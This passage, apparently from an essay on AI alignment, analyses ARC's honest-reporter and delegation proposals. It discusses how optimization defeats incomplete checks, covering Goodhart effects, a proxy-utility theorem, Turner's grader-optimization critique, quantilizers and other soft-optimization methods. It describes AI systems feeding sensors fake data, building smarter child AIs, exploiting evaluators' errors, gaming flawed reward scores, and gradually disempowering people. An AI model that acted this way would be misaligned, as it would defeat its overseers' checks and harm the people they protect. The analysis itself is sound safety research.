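But suppose the flaw makes her look slightly better. Perhaps this Alice slept well because she has stopped worrying about something she should worry about. In the worst case, any flawed candidate beats every sound one, so Alice chooses badly whenever the 10,000 candidates include a flawed one. That happens about 63% of the time, and with 100,000 candidates it is almost certain. The risk grows because the AI considers more candidates, even though flawed ones are just as rare and Alice's judgment is no worse.

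Nobody knows where real cases fall between these extremes. But the example shows that comparing the AI's error rate with the ordinary error rate isn't enough, because it also matters whether the qualities that win Alice's trust tend to come with the flaws she can't see.

Christiano and colleagues write in a footnote that Alice might prefer to delegate to a distribution of people when she suspects "adverse selection", meaning that the person she picks is unusually likely to choose badly. The term comes from insurance, where the customers keenest to buy a policy are often the most likely to claim on it.

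Drawing at random from all 10,000 candidates would bring the risk back to 0.01%, but Alice's preference would then have no effect. She could instead draw at random from her favourite thousand. If all the flawed candidates are in that thousand, the daily risk is about 0.1%. This is far lower than 63%, but over ten years it still gives about a 97% chance of at least one bad handover.

Randomness also helps only if the search hasn't chosen the pool being drawn from. In ARC's version for an uncertain world, each group of delegates picks the distribution it rates highest, so an AI could look for a distribution made up largely of people with the same attractive flaw. Alice's best protection may be her own caution. If she insists on a successor who has had a completely ordinary day, the search has far fewer candidates to choose from, but the procedure doesn't require her to do so.

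## The case that optimization finds what the checks miss

If a planner picks the highest-scoring plan that passes every check, it has no reason to preserve anything that lowers the score and that no check protects. This objection is easy to confuse with other complaints about honest reports, because a bad plan can pass every check in four ways.

A harmful plan can pass the checks in four ways. The reporter may lie, though the argument here assumes it doesn't. The predictor may not know about the harm, so even an honest reporter can't reveal it. The predictor may know, but nobody may think to ask. Or people may ask every clear-cut question and get true, favourable answers, because no such question captures what is wrong. Only this last case counts against narrow elicitation itself.

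### What the predictor doesn't know and people don't ask

Suppose a plan for the SmartVault permanently feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the vault had done nothing. Alignment researchers call this "going into the matrix". The predictor only has to forecast sensor data, which the real diamond no longer affects. To save computation, it could stop tracking the real diamond and reuse the same variable for the simulated one, which behaves just as a diamond would in an undisturbed vault. An honest reporter would translate that variable and answer that the diamond is there, even if a thief has it.

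People could still catch this plan by asking the predictor whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have this information, because its shortcut works only as long as the feed stays fake.

Suppose the plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what this "child AI" will do, but it can predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, just as an amateur playing Magnus Carlsen can predict the result but not his moves. The predictor may then no longer track either the diamond or the sensors, so even its answer about tampering could be wrong. People would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors.

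In both cases a clear-cut question exposes the plan, but each question is less directly about the diamond than the one before. There may be more such cases. Trained predictors may never be this lazy. The cases show only that one could be and still forecast perfectly, which matters to ARC because it wants methods that work in the worst case.

One answer is that an AI that doesn't know where the diamond is can't be plotting to steal it. This is convincing if planning and reporting draw on the same knowledge, but less so if a separate planner understands how its plan works and the predictor sees only the list of actions. Similarly, plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished essay alone. Developers could let the planner share most of its computation with the reporter, or let the reporter read the planner's internal state. Neither would help with a planner that blindly tries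 action sequences and keeps the best, since it has no understanding to read.

Ramana Kumar, commenting under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, distinguished two problems. In the first, a bad world looks good on camera, but people would recognise it as bad if they could see what was happening. In the second, the world has become so strange that people would need to think further to decide how to label it, even if they knew the facts.

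Cotra replied that ARC is working on the first problem and leaving the second aside, which fits ARC's view that people can reject any plan that leads to a strange world. The objection from optimization, however, concerns a world that looks ordinary wherever people check it but has lost something valuable elsewhere.

### Where the pressure comes from

Once a plan clearly passes a check, it gets no extra credit for passing by a wider margin. If Alice is clearly alive, for example, the planner gains nothing by making that even clearer. If the planner picked at random from the passing plans, some of those plans might be bad, but the selection wouldn't favor them. Any pressure towards bad plans comes from how the passing plans are ranked. ARC's proposal ranks them by the delegation score, which rewards the AI for gaining influence on people's behalf.

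Optimizing for any ranking tends to push whatever the ranking leaves out to extremes. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, retells a story about a Soviet factory that made a large number of tiny shoes because its managers were judged on how many it produced. *Edge instantiation*, from the AI alignment reference site Arbital, has a more extreme example. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more.

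*Edge instantiation* is this tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a weird extreme. People find the result bizarre because they were picturing a typical case, but a search for the maximum need not stop at typical cases. Arbital also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that optimizing some variables tends to set the unconstrained ones to extreme values. For instance, an AI that makes people as safe as possible would reduce their freedom to zero.

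A pass/fail goal doesn't avoid this, because an AI can still maximize its probability of passing. Suppose an AI gets 1 point if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Four thousand buckets earn no more than four, but the AI can't be certain of success. It may calculate that building helpers to keep refilling the cauldron raises its chance of the point from 99.9% to 99.99%, and so flood the workshop. A planner that maximizes the probability of passing ARC's checks would be under the same kind of pressure.

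People could instead accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of passing and give no credit for a higher chance. Arbital answers that flooding the workshop also meets this standard, and some other part of the AI may happen to prefer it. For example, the routine that suggests plans might be trying to save its own disk space. The AI might also meet the standard by building another AI that maximizes the chance of passing.

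These examples show that an extreme plan could win for an irrelevant reason, not that it usually would. Saving disk space has no obvious connection to floods. Ranking plans by influence is more worrying, because taking resources from unprotected goods is a direct way to gain influence.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which this kind of trade becomes ruinous. In its model, a human can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

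The human gives the robot a proxy goal that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and increases with each of them. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or it keeps increasing the proxy without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy must be at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

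This may be harmless if the floors are high enough. The main theorem covers the case where they aren't. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Under this condition, for any u, any proxy and any attribute the proxy leaves out, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that the robot eventually brings the human's utility down to u or below. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some proxy.

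The proof repeats the trade, starting from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly and using what this frees to raise a mentioned one produces a state with a higher proxy score than *any* state worth at least u. A robot that keeps pushing its proxy towards the maximum must eventually exceed the highest score among those states, and from then on every state it reaches is worth less than u. This holds for any algorithm the robot uses.

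Ordinary diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact, given some technical conditions. The main requirement is that the utility people get per unit of budget spent on a good falls as they have more of it, and eventually shrinks towards zero.

As an example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, partly because well-being is hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility improves for a while, levels off and then falls quickly.

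How far the total falls depends on the floors. If none of the four can go below zero, the best split gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality gives those two about 7.07 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1. This loss is serious, but the theorem allows unlimited loss when the floors are very low.

### Which of the conditions honest reports meet

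ARC's checks are like floors, since people won't accept a plan that takes Alice's health below the required level. They aren't a proxy in the paper's sense, because a proxy has to keep rising as its attributes rise, while a check stops mattering once a plan passes it. The ranking of the plans that pass is closer to the robot's proxy, at least if that ranking mostly tracks influence.

In practice, the delegation score omits any good that is missed by both Alice's questions and the AI's rough predictions of what later delegates will want. Today's Alice chooses her first delegate using only what she can judge, and ARC expects the AI to predict very little about what the later ones will want. This weakens an objection ARC could make, that the score leaves nothing out because later delegates can count whatever they have learned to value.

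The theorem also assumes that at least one of the omitted goods can fall a long way, which is easy to grant for an AI powerful enough to reshape the future. The shared budget is a stronger assumption, because it means that every good uses resources that the AI could put toward its score. The theorem describes where optimization ends, so it doesn't establish how much optimization people could safely use before that point.

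### Ten units to divide

In this invented example, an AI has ten units of resources to divide among health, security, freedom to revise one's values, and influence held for humans. The checks require at least two units each for health and security. Nobody has found a clear-cut check for freedom. The AI ranks the passing plans by how much influence they hold for humans.

Let the worth of each good be the square root of the units it gets, to reflect diminishing returns. The table shows the total worth without influence and then with it.

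| Health | Security | Freedom | Influence | Worth of the first three | Worth of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.20 | 6.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.74 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.24 | 6.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.83 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |

Every row passes, and the planner chooses the last one. Compared with the first row, the goods people enjoy directly have lost almost half their value. Influence makes up for some of this loss, but the total is still lower.

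People don't become worse off at every step from the first row to the last. Some extra influence is worth having, and with four units of it they are still slightly better off than at the start. Most of the damage comes from the last unit taken from freedom. But the table assumes that the AI cuts the first three goods evenly until it reaches the limits set by the checks, and the ranking doesn't reward even cuts. The AI could get the same four units of influence from a split of 3, 3, 0, 4, which is worth only 5.46.

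ARC would probably say that simple addition ignores what influence is for. People could later use those six units to get their freedom back, which would make the loss temporary, but only if they still wanted it back. People who can't revise their values may also never become the wiser people who are meant to use the influence. If influence is worth little without the freedom to change one's mind about it, the last row should score much lower than 5.28.

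### Adding another check

People who foresaw the result in the last row might look harder for a clear-cut question about freedom and require two units of it. The planner would then choose 2, 2, 2, 4, which is slightly better overall than the starting point. With only four goods, one more check solves the problem.

The real world has many more goods, and nobody has a complete list. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what may happen when people keep extending an incomplete list. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. When it switches to cocaine, they penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts designing a new drug.

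Later the AI plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. Each new plan is the closest one that the penalties don't cover. After the programmers ban advertising too, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and everything seems fine. Once it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, it finds a way to make people's brains produce extreme amounts of opiates.

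The story is invented, but Arbital gives conditions for expecting the pattern. When people block one plan, the AI's search must be able to find a similar plan that serves the same purpose. The space of plans must be too rich for people to describe all the similar ones. And people must lack an exact definition of what they value. Banning the centre square in tic-tac-toe is safe because anyone can check that no other square is a near-substitute. The pattern Arbital describes is closer to companies making a small change to a profitable practice to keep to the letter of a new law.

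One commenter on the entry doubted that anyone sensible would build such an AI, because maximizing something with ad hoc exceptions "looks totally doomed". The reply was that the two of them might really disagree about whether advanced AIs will maximize anything over a rich space of options. ARC's boldest claim allows for such maximizing, since ARC hopes for a score that an AI could safely maximize.

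Arbital recommends that people approve certain kinds of plan and have the AI stay within them, rather than ban bad plans one by one. ARC's question about why people look well works a bit like this, since only the ordinary explanation passes, which makes it much harder to evade than a list of named disasters. But a plan can take a great deal from people without changing how the picture comes to show that they are well.

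### When a high score is mostly error

A search can also go wrong when the score covers everything that matters but measures some of it inaccurately. Suppose a plan's score is its true worth plus an error that is independent of that worth. How much a strong search helps then depends on how common very large errors are.

Suppose true worth and error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and a plan that scores 100 is worth 50. The score is higher than the plan's true worth, but searching harder still finds better plans.

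Suppose instead that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get bigger. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. It has a single hump like the bell curve, but huge values are far more common. With standard Cauchy error, a plan that scores 3 is worth about 0.7 on average, one that scores 10 about 0.2, and one that scores 100 about 0.02. True worth almost never gets near 100, so a score that high is nearly always due to an enormous error, and the plan is hardly better than one picked at random.

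If a random plan that passes the checks is acceptable, a search ruined by heavy-tailed error wastes effort but does no more harm than picking at random. Such a search becomes dangerous if large errors tend to come with large losses, as they would if the AI got its high score by removing something that people don't check. The errors are then no longer independent of the plans' worth, and the best-looking plans can be worse than average.

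We don't know which of these cases would describe a delegation score, because nobody has a working one to measure. Influence could be a source of very large errors, because one plan might gain a million times as much of it as another, while people's daily lives vary far less. If people can't use some of that influence, the score could be very wrong. But if they can, a strong search for high scores is finding plans that are worth much more.

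### Goods that don't compete, and searches that stop early

The objection is weaker if the goods that no check covers don't compete with the score for resources. A powerful AI may need almost no resources to preserve friendship, jokes and the chance to change one's mind. Some of these goods may even help the AI raise the score, if free and well-informed people make better use of influence. Raising the score would then protect these goods.

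However, a planner that strictly ranks plans by expected influence would give up freedom even if keeping it took very few resources. Suppose that in the ten-unit world freedom needed only a thousandth of a unit. The planner could have 5.999 units of influence with freedom or 6 without it, and it would take the 6. People who treated such plans as tied could keep their freedom and lose almost no influence. Freedom might also reduce expected influence by more than the resources it uses, since free people can decide to give influence away, and the planner would count that as a risk.

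Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remove the competition by requiring the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. A suitable proxy then rises only if the human is better off. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. An honest reporter could confirm that a plan leaves something unchanged, but only if people can ask about it clearly.

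The other reply is that people needn't push the search that far. In the recommendation example, utility rose at first, and in the table, the first few units of influence did no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this in a version of their model where the human checks on the robot at regular intervals and can keep or replace its goal, or switch the robot off.

In the worst case these check-ins achieve nothing, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of some unmentioned good for a tiny improvement in its score. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Check-ins work better with an "efficient" robot, which gives up an unmentioned good only if it puts all the resources this frees into increasing the proxy. The human writes a proxy from the J attributes that currently give the most utility for the budget they use. Close enough to the starting point, any increase in this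 proxy is a real improvement. Each time the robot reaches the edge of that region, the human writes a new proxy. This works only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than the human can respond or interfere with the human's ability to change its goal.

ARC's chain of delegates is similar in that each new delegate can revise what counts as good. But the human in the model can see the level of every attribute and knows which ones matter most at the time. ARC's delegates are predicted people who learn about the world through clear-cut questions. If something that no question captures were disappearing, they wouldn't know to revise the goal.

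The same difficulty affects any plan to optimize a little and then stop. In the table, the best stopping point is two and a half units of influence, and going past four leaves people worse off than at the start. But the results of the checks are favourable in every row, so a limit on the search would have to come from something other than the checks.

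## The case against maximizing the reports at all

The AI's own goals could limit its search. In ARC's bold version, a planner searches for the highest score, and people try to design a score that stays reliable under that search. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this setup is a mistake no matter how good the score is. He calls it *grader optimization*, meaning that the agent aims for a high evaluation of its plans rather than for what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

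Turner's list of schemes to abandon includes one where the AI aims to have an honest ELK reporter report that the diamond is in the room. It also includes indirect normativity when the AI is motivated to get high marks from an idealized judge, which covers the delegation score.

### The child who works for good marks

Turner imagines a mother whose son gets into trouble at school. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. As long as she is smarter than he is, he does his homework in both cases.

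As the boy with the second motive grows up, he notices that his model of his mother scores plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the man. He works a little less and spends more time at the gym. Once he understands her judgment in full detail, he finds a meaningless scribble that would make the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, a score no homework could match.

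The boy who cares about working hard can also go wrong. One commenter imagined him reading about brain surgery and asking a friend to operate on him to make him less distracted. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that this boy runs into errors by accident, while the other boy looks for them and gets better at finding them.

Turner accepts some uses of grades. Rewarding an AI during training when it touches a diamond might produce an AI that wants diamonds, and a person who picks the most enjoyable of five plans for the evening is just planning. His argument also applies when the agent can't physically tamper with the evaluator. If the evaluation were whatever Einstein would say about a plan after long thought, the agent would look for plans that Einstein would overrate.

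The danger grows with the number of plans. Someone who picks the top-rated option from a long list tends to pick one they have overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The effect is mild when someone chooses among three research projects, but Turner thinks it is fatal when a superintelligence searches everything it could do. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of that intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

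An evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a plan's score never differs from its true worth by more than ε. The best plan then scores at least its true worth minus ε, and the top-scoring plan scores at least as high. Since the top-scoring plan's true worth is at most ε below its score, it is worth at most 2ε less than the best plan.

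The condition has to hold for *every* plan the AI can choose, but tests only show the errors on plans that somebody tried. According to the same paper, errors that look small in testing may be much larger on the plans a search reaches. Turner is in effect predicting that people will never get ε small for every plan.

### When the answers are true

An honest reporter answers part of Turner's argument, because no adversarial input can make it report that Alice is alive when she is dead. But Alice still has to use true answers to judge whom to trust, and a planner optimized to gain her trust can search for true facts that impress her more than they should. Turner's argument applies to that judgment almost unchanged, with Alice in place of the mother.

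It fits less well when the questions leave something out. In the ten-unit example, the AI gave up people's freedom for more influence. Every answer was true, and the AI had no need to mislead anyone because none of the questions were about freedom.

Turner discusses a similar case, an evaluator that can't score any plan above 1. Some good plans might score 1, but he expects that many bad ones would too. His claim is about how many of the outcomes that pass a check are bad. Giving the AI a different motive doesn't change that number and could only change which of the passing outcomes the AI prefers.

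Whether Turner's remedy protects freedom depends on what the AI wants instead of high marks. An AI that wanted people to be free wouldn't trade their freedom away. But if its developers made it directly want only the things in the example's score and checks (health, security and influence held for humans), it would give up freedom just as the planner did, without trying to get high marks from anyone. Turner's remedy removes the motive to mislead, but it protects freedom only if training also gets the AI to value goods that people can't put into clear-cut questions. That could happen, since people show that they care about freedom in many ways they would struggle to turn into a test, but an argument against grader optimization doesn't show that it will.

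Turner makes an exception for a score that gives 1 to a few plans people have written out in advance and 0 to everything else. An AI can safely maximize that score because there is nothing to fool. He expects this safety to disappear once people use a score to confirm good outcomes they couldn't have brought about themselves, which is what ARC wants honest reports for.

### Values that come out slightly wrong

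Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Turner had compared a flawed evaluator with flawless values. Any useful AI has to select its plans strongly for something. An AI that selects for high evaluations may trick the evaluator, but one that acts on values it learned in training may have learned values people didn't intend. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

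The same thing could happen with diamonds. Developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward an AI for producing them, and so teach it to want pictures. Or the AI might learn to want pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah would therefore keep working on better oversight even if he agreed that AIs should want things directly. An honest reporter would help here too, by telling the developers that the diamonds were only pictures before they gave the reward.

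Turner pointed out that people usually consider two or three plans, not every possible one. Shah argued that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because some process has to produce them. A system could search through a million candidates before showing Alice three, or training could have led it to generate plans that look better than they are.

Turner answered that an evaluator needs a kind of perfection that values don't. An AI with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds. Turner thinks of values as many separate influences on decisions, some of which matter only in certain situations, so weakening one needn't ruin everything. But even one plan that the evaluator badly overrates is a serious problem,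 because the agent is searching for plans that the evaluator rates highly.

Shah was also happy to ignore the gap between his present values and his ideal ones. He worried more about the quartz, because an AI with the wrong value will optimize hard for the wrong thing. He thought an imperfect evaluator could still be robust enough that the agent couldn't exploit its errors. Developers who give an AI a direct goal must choose between diamonds and sapphires, but an evaluator that is still uncertain can give its highest mark to a plan that helps people choose. ARC's delegation score relies on this advantage.

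Turner and Shah disagreed about where grader optimization begins. Turner had written pseudocode for an AI that wants diamonds and improves its plan by proposing changes and predicting how many diamonds would result. Shah asked why that didn't count as maximizing an evaluation. Turner offered several definitions but admitted he was still somewhat confused about the exact line. His fullest answer was that a vegan and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating plans differently. Likewise, he argued, an AI rewarded in training for making diamonds would rarely think of attacking its own diamond-counter. Shah replied that safety then depends on the training history, which Turner's argument had left out.

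Shah is more convincing on this point. Turner gives a good reason not to want an AI that searches for ways to get high ratings, but he doesn't show that the alternative is easier to build. Shah claimed only that it's unclear which would work better.

### Picking at random from the better plans

People could also keep the score but search less hard, which is called soft optimization. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known version, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, suggests a distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

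Call the trusted distribution D, so that D(a) is the probability of plan a. The quantilizer sorts the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws one of the remaining plans in proportion to D. Throwing away the rest makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is its new probability, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a does and the score misses, with h(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

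expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

This works well against harmful outcomes that pass the checks, because nobody has to know what the harm is. For example, people don't need a clear-cut question about freedom if the plans in D seldom destroy it.

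Suppose one plan in a million is harmful and each harmful plan does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm under D is then 0.000001. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001. In the worst case, the AI has a million equally likely plans, the harmful one is among the thousand best, and the AI picks it one time in a thousand. With q = 0.000001, the bound rises to 1, which is the harm from choosing the harmful plan every time. The guarantee is then useless, because the AI always takes the top plan, which may be the harmful one.

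Checks reduce the safety margin. If only one plan in a hundred passes them and the quantilizer draws from the best thousandth of those, it is choosing from only a hundred-thousandth of the original plans, and the bound on the harm the checks miss rises to 0.1. Repeated decisions reduce the margin further, as in the chain of delegates. A 0.001 chance of harm per decision becomes about a 63% chance of at least one harm over a thousand independent decisions.

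Using a quantilizer addresses the concern, raised on Arbital, that an AI with a modest target might meet it by building a maximizer. If people hardly ever do that, the plan is rare in D, and the bound limits how often the AI chooses it.

### Unnoticed benefits and untrustworthy plans

The bound assumes that whatever the score misses is harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes the case where the score also misses some benefits. Suppose 90% of ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9. These effects average to zero, so D looks safe. But if the harmful plans have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from them and causes a harm of 9 every time.

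Carey's version of the guarantee allows for this as long as the hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, the guarantee holds only for copying D exactly. This matters for the goods that no check covers, because ordinary human plans probably preserve many of them without anyone noticing.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, so a maximizer parked it on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. In another, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever.

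Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the humans only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave any guarantee. This shows that a real system can lose the benefit, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers.

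A trusted D is also hard to find. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would carry out a task. The model might imitate someone who wrongly believes he is good, or a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes pandemics more likely. As q shrinks, the top answers may come from something stranger, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. If D contains many such plans, dividing its expected harm by q gives a large number.

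Drawing a plan at random from all possible plans would avoid the need to imitate anyone, but it gives no reason to expect safety. Turner suspected that even a random plan from among those that produce enough diamonds might tend to involve building a dangerous superintelligence. In a discussion of risk-averse AIs in the research group Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

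### Newer ways to restrain a search

A smoother kind of soft optimization shifts probability toward higher-scoring outcomes without ruling any out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies this with a "Boltzmann optimizer", which in the standard form multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales, where k measures optimizing power. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k grows without limit, the probability of scoring above any level short of the maximum approaches 1.

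Suppose again that one plan in a million is harmful, and that it scores one point more than the others, which all score the same. At k = 10 the AI picks it about 2% of the time, at k = 14 about 55%, and at k = 20 almost always. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would pick it at most one time in a thousand, however high it scored. Making the search softer isn't enough if a harmful plan can gain a huge amount of influence, because a large enough lead in score overcomes any fixed k.

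Another approach penalizes the AI for departing from a safe default action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) subtracts λΔ from each action's score, where Δ measures the departure and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper derives a safe λ of at most B/κ, where κ is a margin that reflects how well the overseers' signals pick out harmful actions. Roughly, if a harmful action can score at most B = 10 points above the default and has a Δ of at least κ = 2, then λ = 5 is enough to cancel its advantage. If κ is only 0.01, λ has to be 1,000, and the AI will also reject many useful actions.

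If no overseer's signal detects a harm, that harm has no margin, and no value of λ is guaranteed to be enough. To protect goods that no clear-cut question captures, the penalty would have to apply to strangeness in general, which would also discourage useful inventions.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by having it believe that a large negative reward, −L, is possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it tends to avoid untested schemes. For example, if L is 100 and the agent already gets 0.9, a new scheme with a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100 is worth only −0.01 on average. Whenever the predicted value drops below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over.

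Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if a sufficiently short program can recognise a kind of event, the agent's own optimizing never causes such an event before a mentor has. This improves on a list of checks because people don't have to think of the right question in advance. But the harm must have a short description, and a slow loss of something that nobody can define may not have one. A mentor may also have already caused a small version of that loss.

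### The cost of holding back

Most of these methods gain safety by giving up capability. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks a plan roughly as good as the best of a thousand human plans. That is about ten bits of selection, since 2^10 is about a thousand, and the simplest way to get them is to generate about a thousand plans. Each further bit doubles both the number of plans the AI has to generate and the bound on expected harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers might do better to train a bigger model for longer. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected plans to save computation, though that wouldn't make the plans any safer.

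Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers on similar grounds. Limiting the amount of optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts, so the company doesn't expect it to be worthwhile. The company is more positive about "myopic" optimization with approval feedback, where the agent optimizes each step separately, using an overseer's approval in place of the later consequences. The paper cites 2025 experiments in which this prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step tricks.

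Turner agrees that an agent choosing a single action has far fewer ways to mislead an overseer than one choosing a whole plan. He still expects problems if a single action can contain as much information as three paragraphs of English.

ARC wants the AI with a reporter to perform about as well as the original AI, because people who accept a large handicap may lose to others who don't. Strategy-stealing, in which Alice's AI copies whatever a rival does to gain resources, also fails if her AI can't plan as well as the rival's. A commenter on Turner's first essay similarly argued that refusing to build AIs that search for high-scoring plans is fine if planning turns out not to matter much, or if everyone can be persuaded to refuse. Otherwise, somebody has to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning.

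Turner thought this had the competition backwards. An agent that considers every plan wastes effort defending its judgment against the plans most likely to corrupt it. A sensible agent would avoid considering those plans, as people avoid dwelling on ideas they expect to harm them. Wei Dai, another commenter, wasn't reassured, because people already try to avoid such ideas and still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think this affected his point about agents that maximize an evaluation. Dai answered that people run into these ideas even though they search only a little. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and could run into them just as often.

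## Does every bad outcome disturb something clear-cut?

If every bad outcome failed at least one clear-cut check, the checks would stop a bad plan however hard the planner had searched for it. People would then have less need to restrain the search.

Christiano and colleagues come close to claiming that every bad outcome disturbs something clear-cut, but they claim only that the answers are clear in a world that is going well. To rely on the checks, people need to know that in a world going badly, some answer is unfavourable or unclear. The first claim doesn't imply the second, so the checks could still miss bad outcomes.

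### Five outcomes

The table runs five outcomes through the checks. In each case the reporter is honest and the predictor knows the relevant facts.

| Outcome | Questions people could ask | Verdict | Do people agree that it's bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes replace people | Is this the person who was here yesterday? | Fail | Yes |
| Dormant machines sit in people's neurons | Is she healthy? Are there machines in her brain? | Pass on health, fail on machines if anyone asks | Mostly, if she never consented |
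| People are healthy and fed but have gradually lost influence over their institutions | Are they fed? Do they hold elections? Do they still decide? | Pass on food and elections, ambiguous on deciding | Mostly, if they can't get the influence back |
| People live contented lives that have become narrow and dependent | Is she healthy and happy? Could she manage without the AI? | Pass on health and happiness; she couldn't manage alone, but few people would count that as a failure | No |
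| Someone mistreats beings to whom human moral concepts don't clearly apply | Are the people safe? Is the being suffering? | Pass on people, ambiguous on suffering | No |

ARC designed its questions to handle lookalikes. As with the chair, asking why Bob looks the same would expose the swap even if kidnappers replaced him a few cells at a time.

The dormant machines are harder to catch. Christiano and colleagues say outright that they won't ask the AI to report neurons full of tiny machines that could affect when the neurons fire but aren't doing much yet. Asking why Bob says "Paris" doesn't help, because he still says it for the usual reason. A direct question about machines would work, though it wouldn't settle whether the machines are bad. A patient with epilepsy may want an implant that does nothing until a seizure starts. It would be more useful to ask whether she agreed to it and who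 can switch it on, and both questions have clear answers. Clear-cut questions can therefore handle this case if people think of them. (What someone might later use the machines for is a matter of deliberate influence on people's values, which ARC treats separately.)

The narrow life passes clear-cut checks more easily. Suppose Alice has stopped seeing her friends because the AI is better company, and she can't plan a week without it. Her doctor finds her healthy, and she honestly says she is happy. Most people today couldn't feed themselves without farmers and lorries, so a check on dependence would have to specify which kinds are bad, and people disagree about that.

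### Healthy people who no longer run anything

In 2025 Kulveit and co-authors named people's loss of influence over institutions *gradual disempowerment*. They argued that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI seizing it and without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

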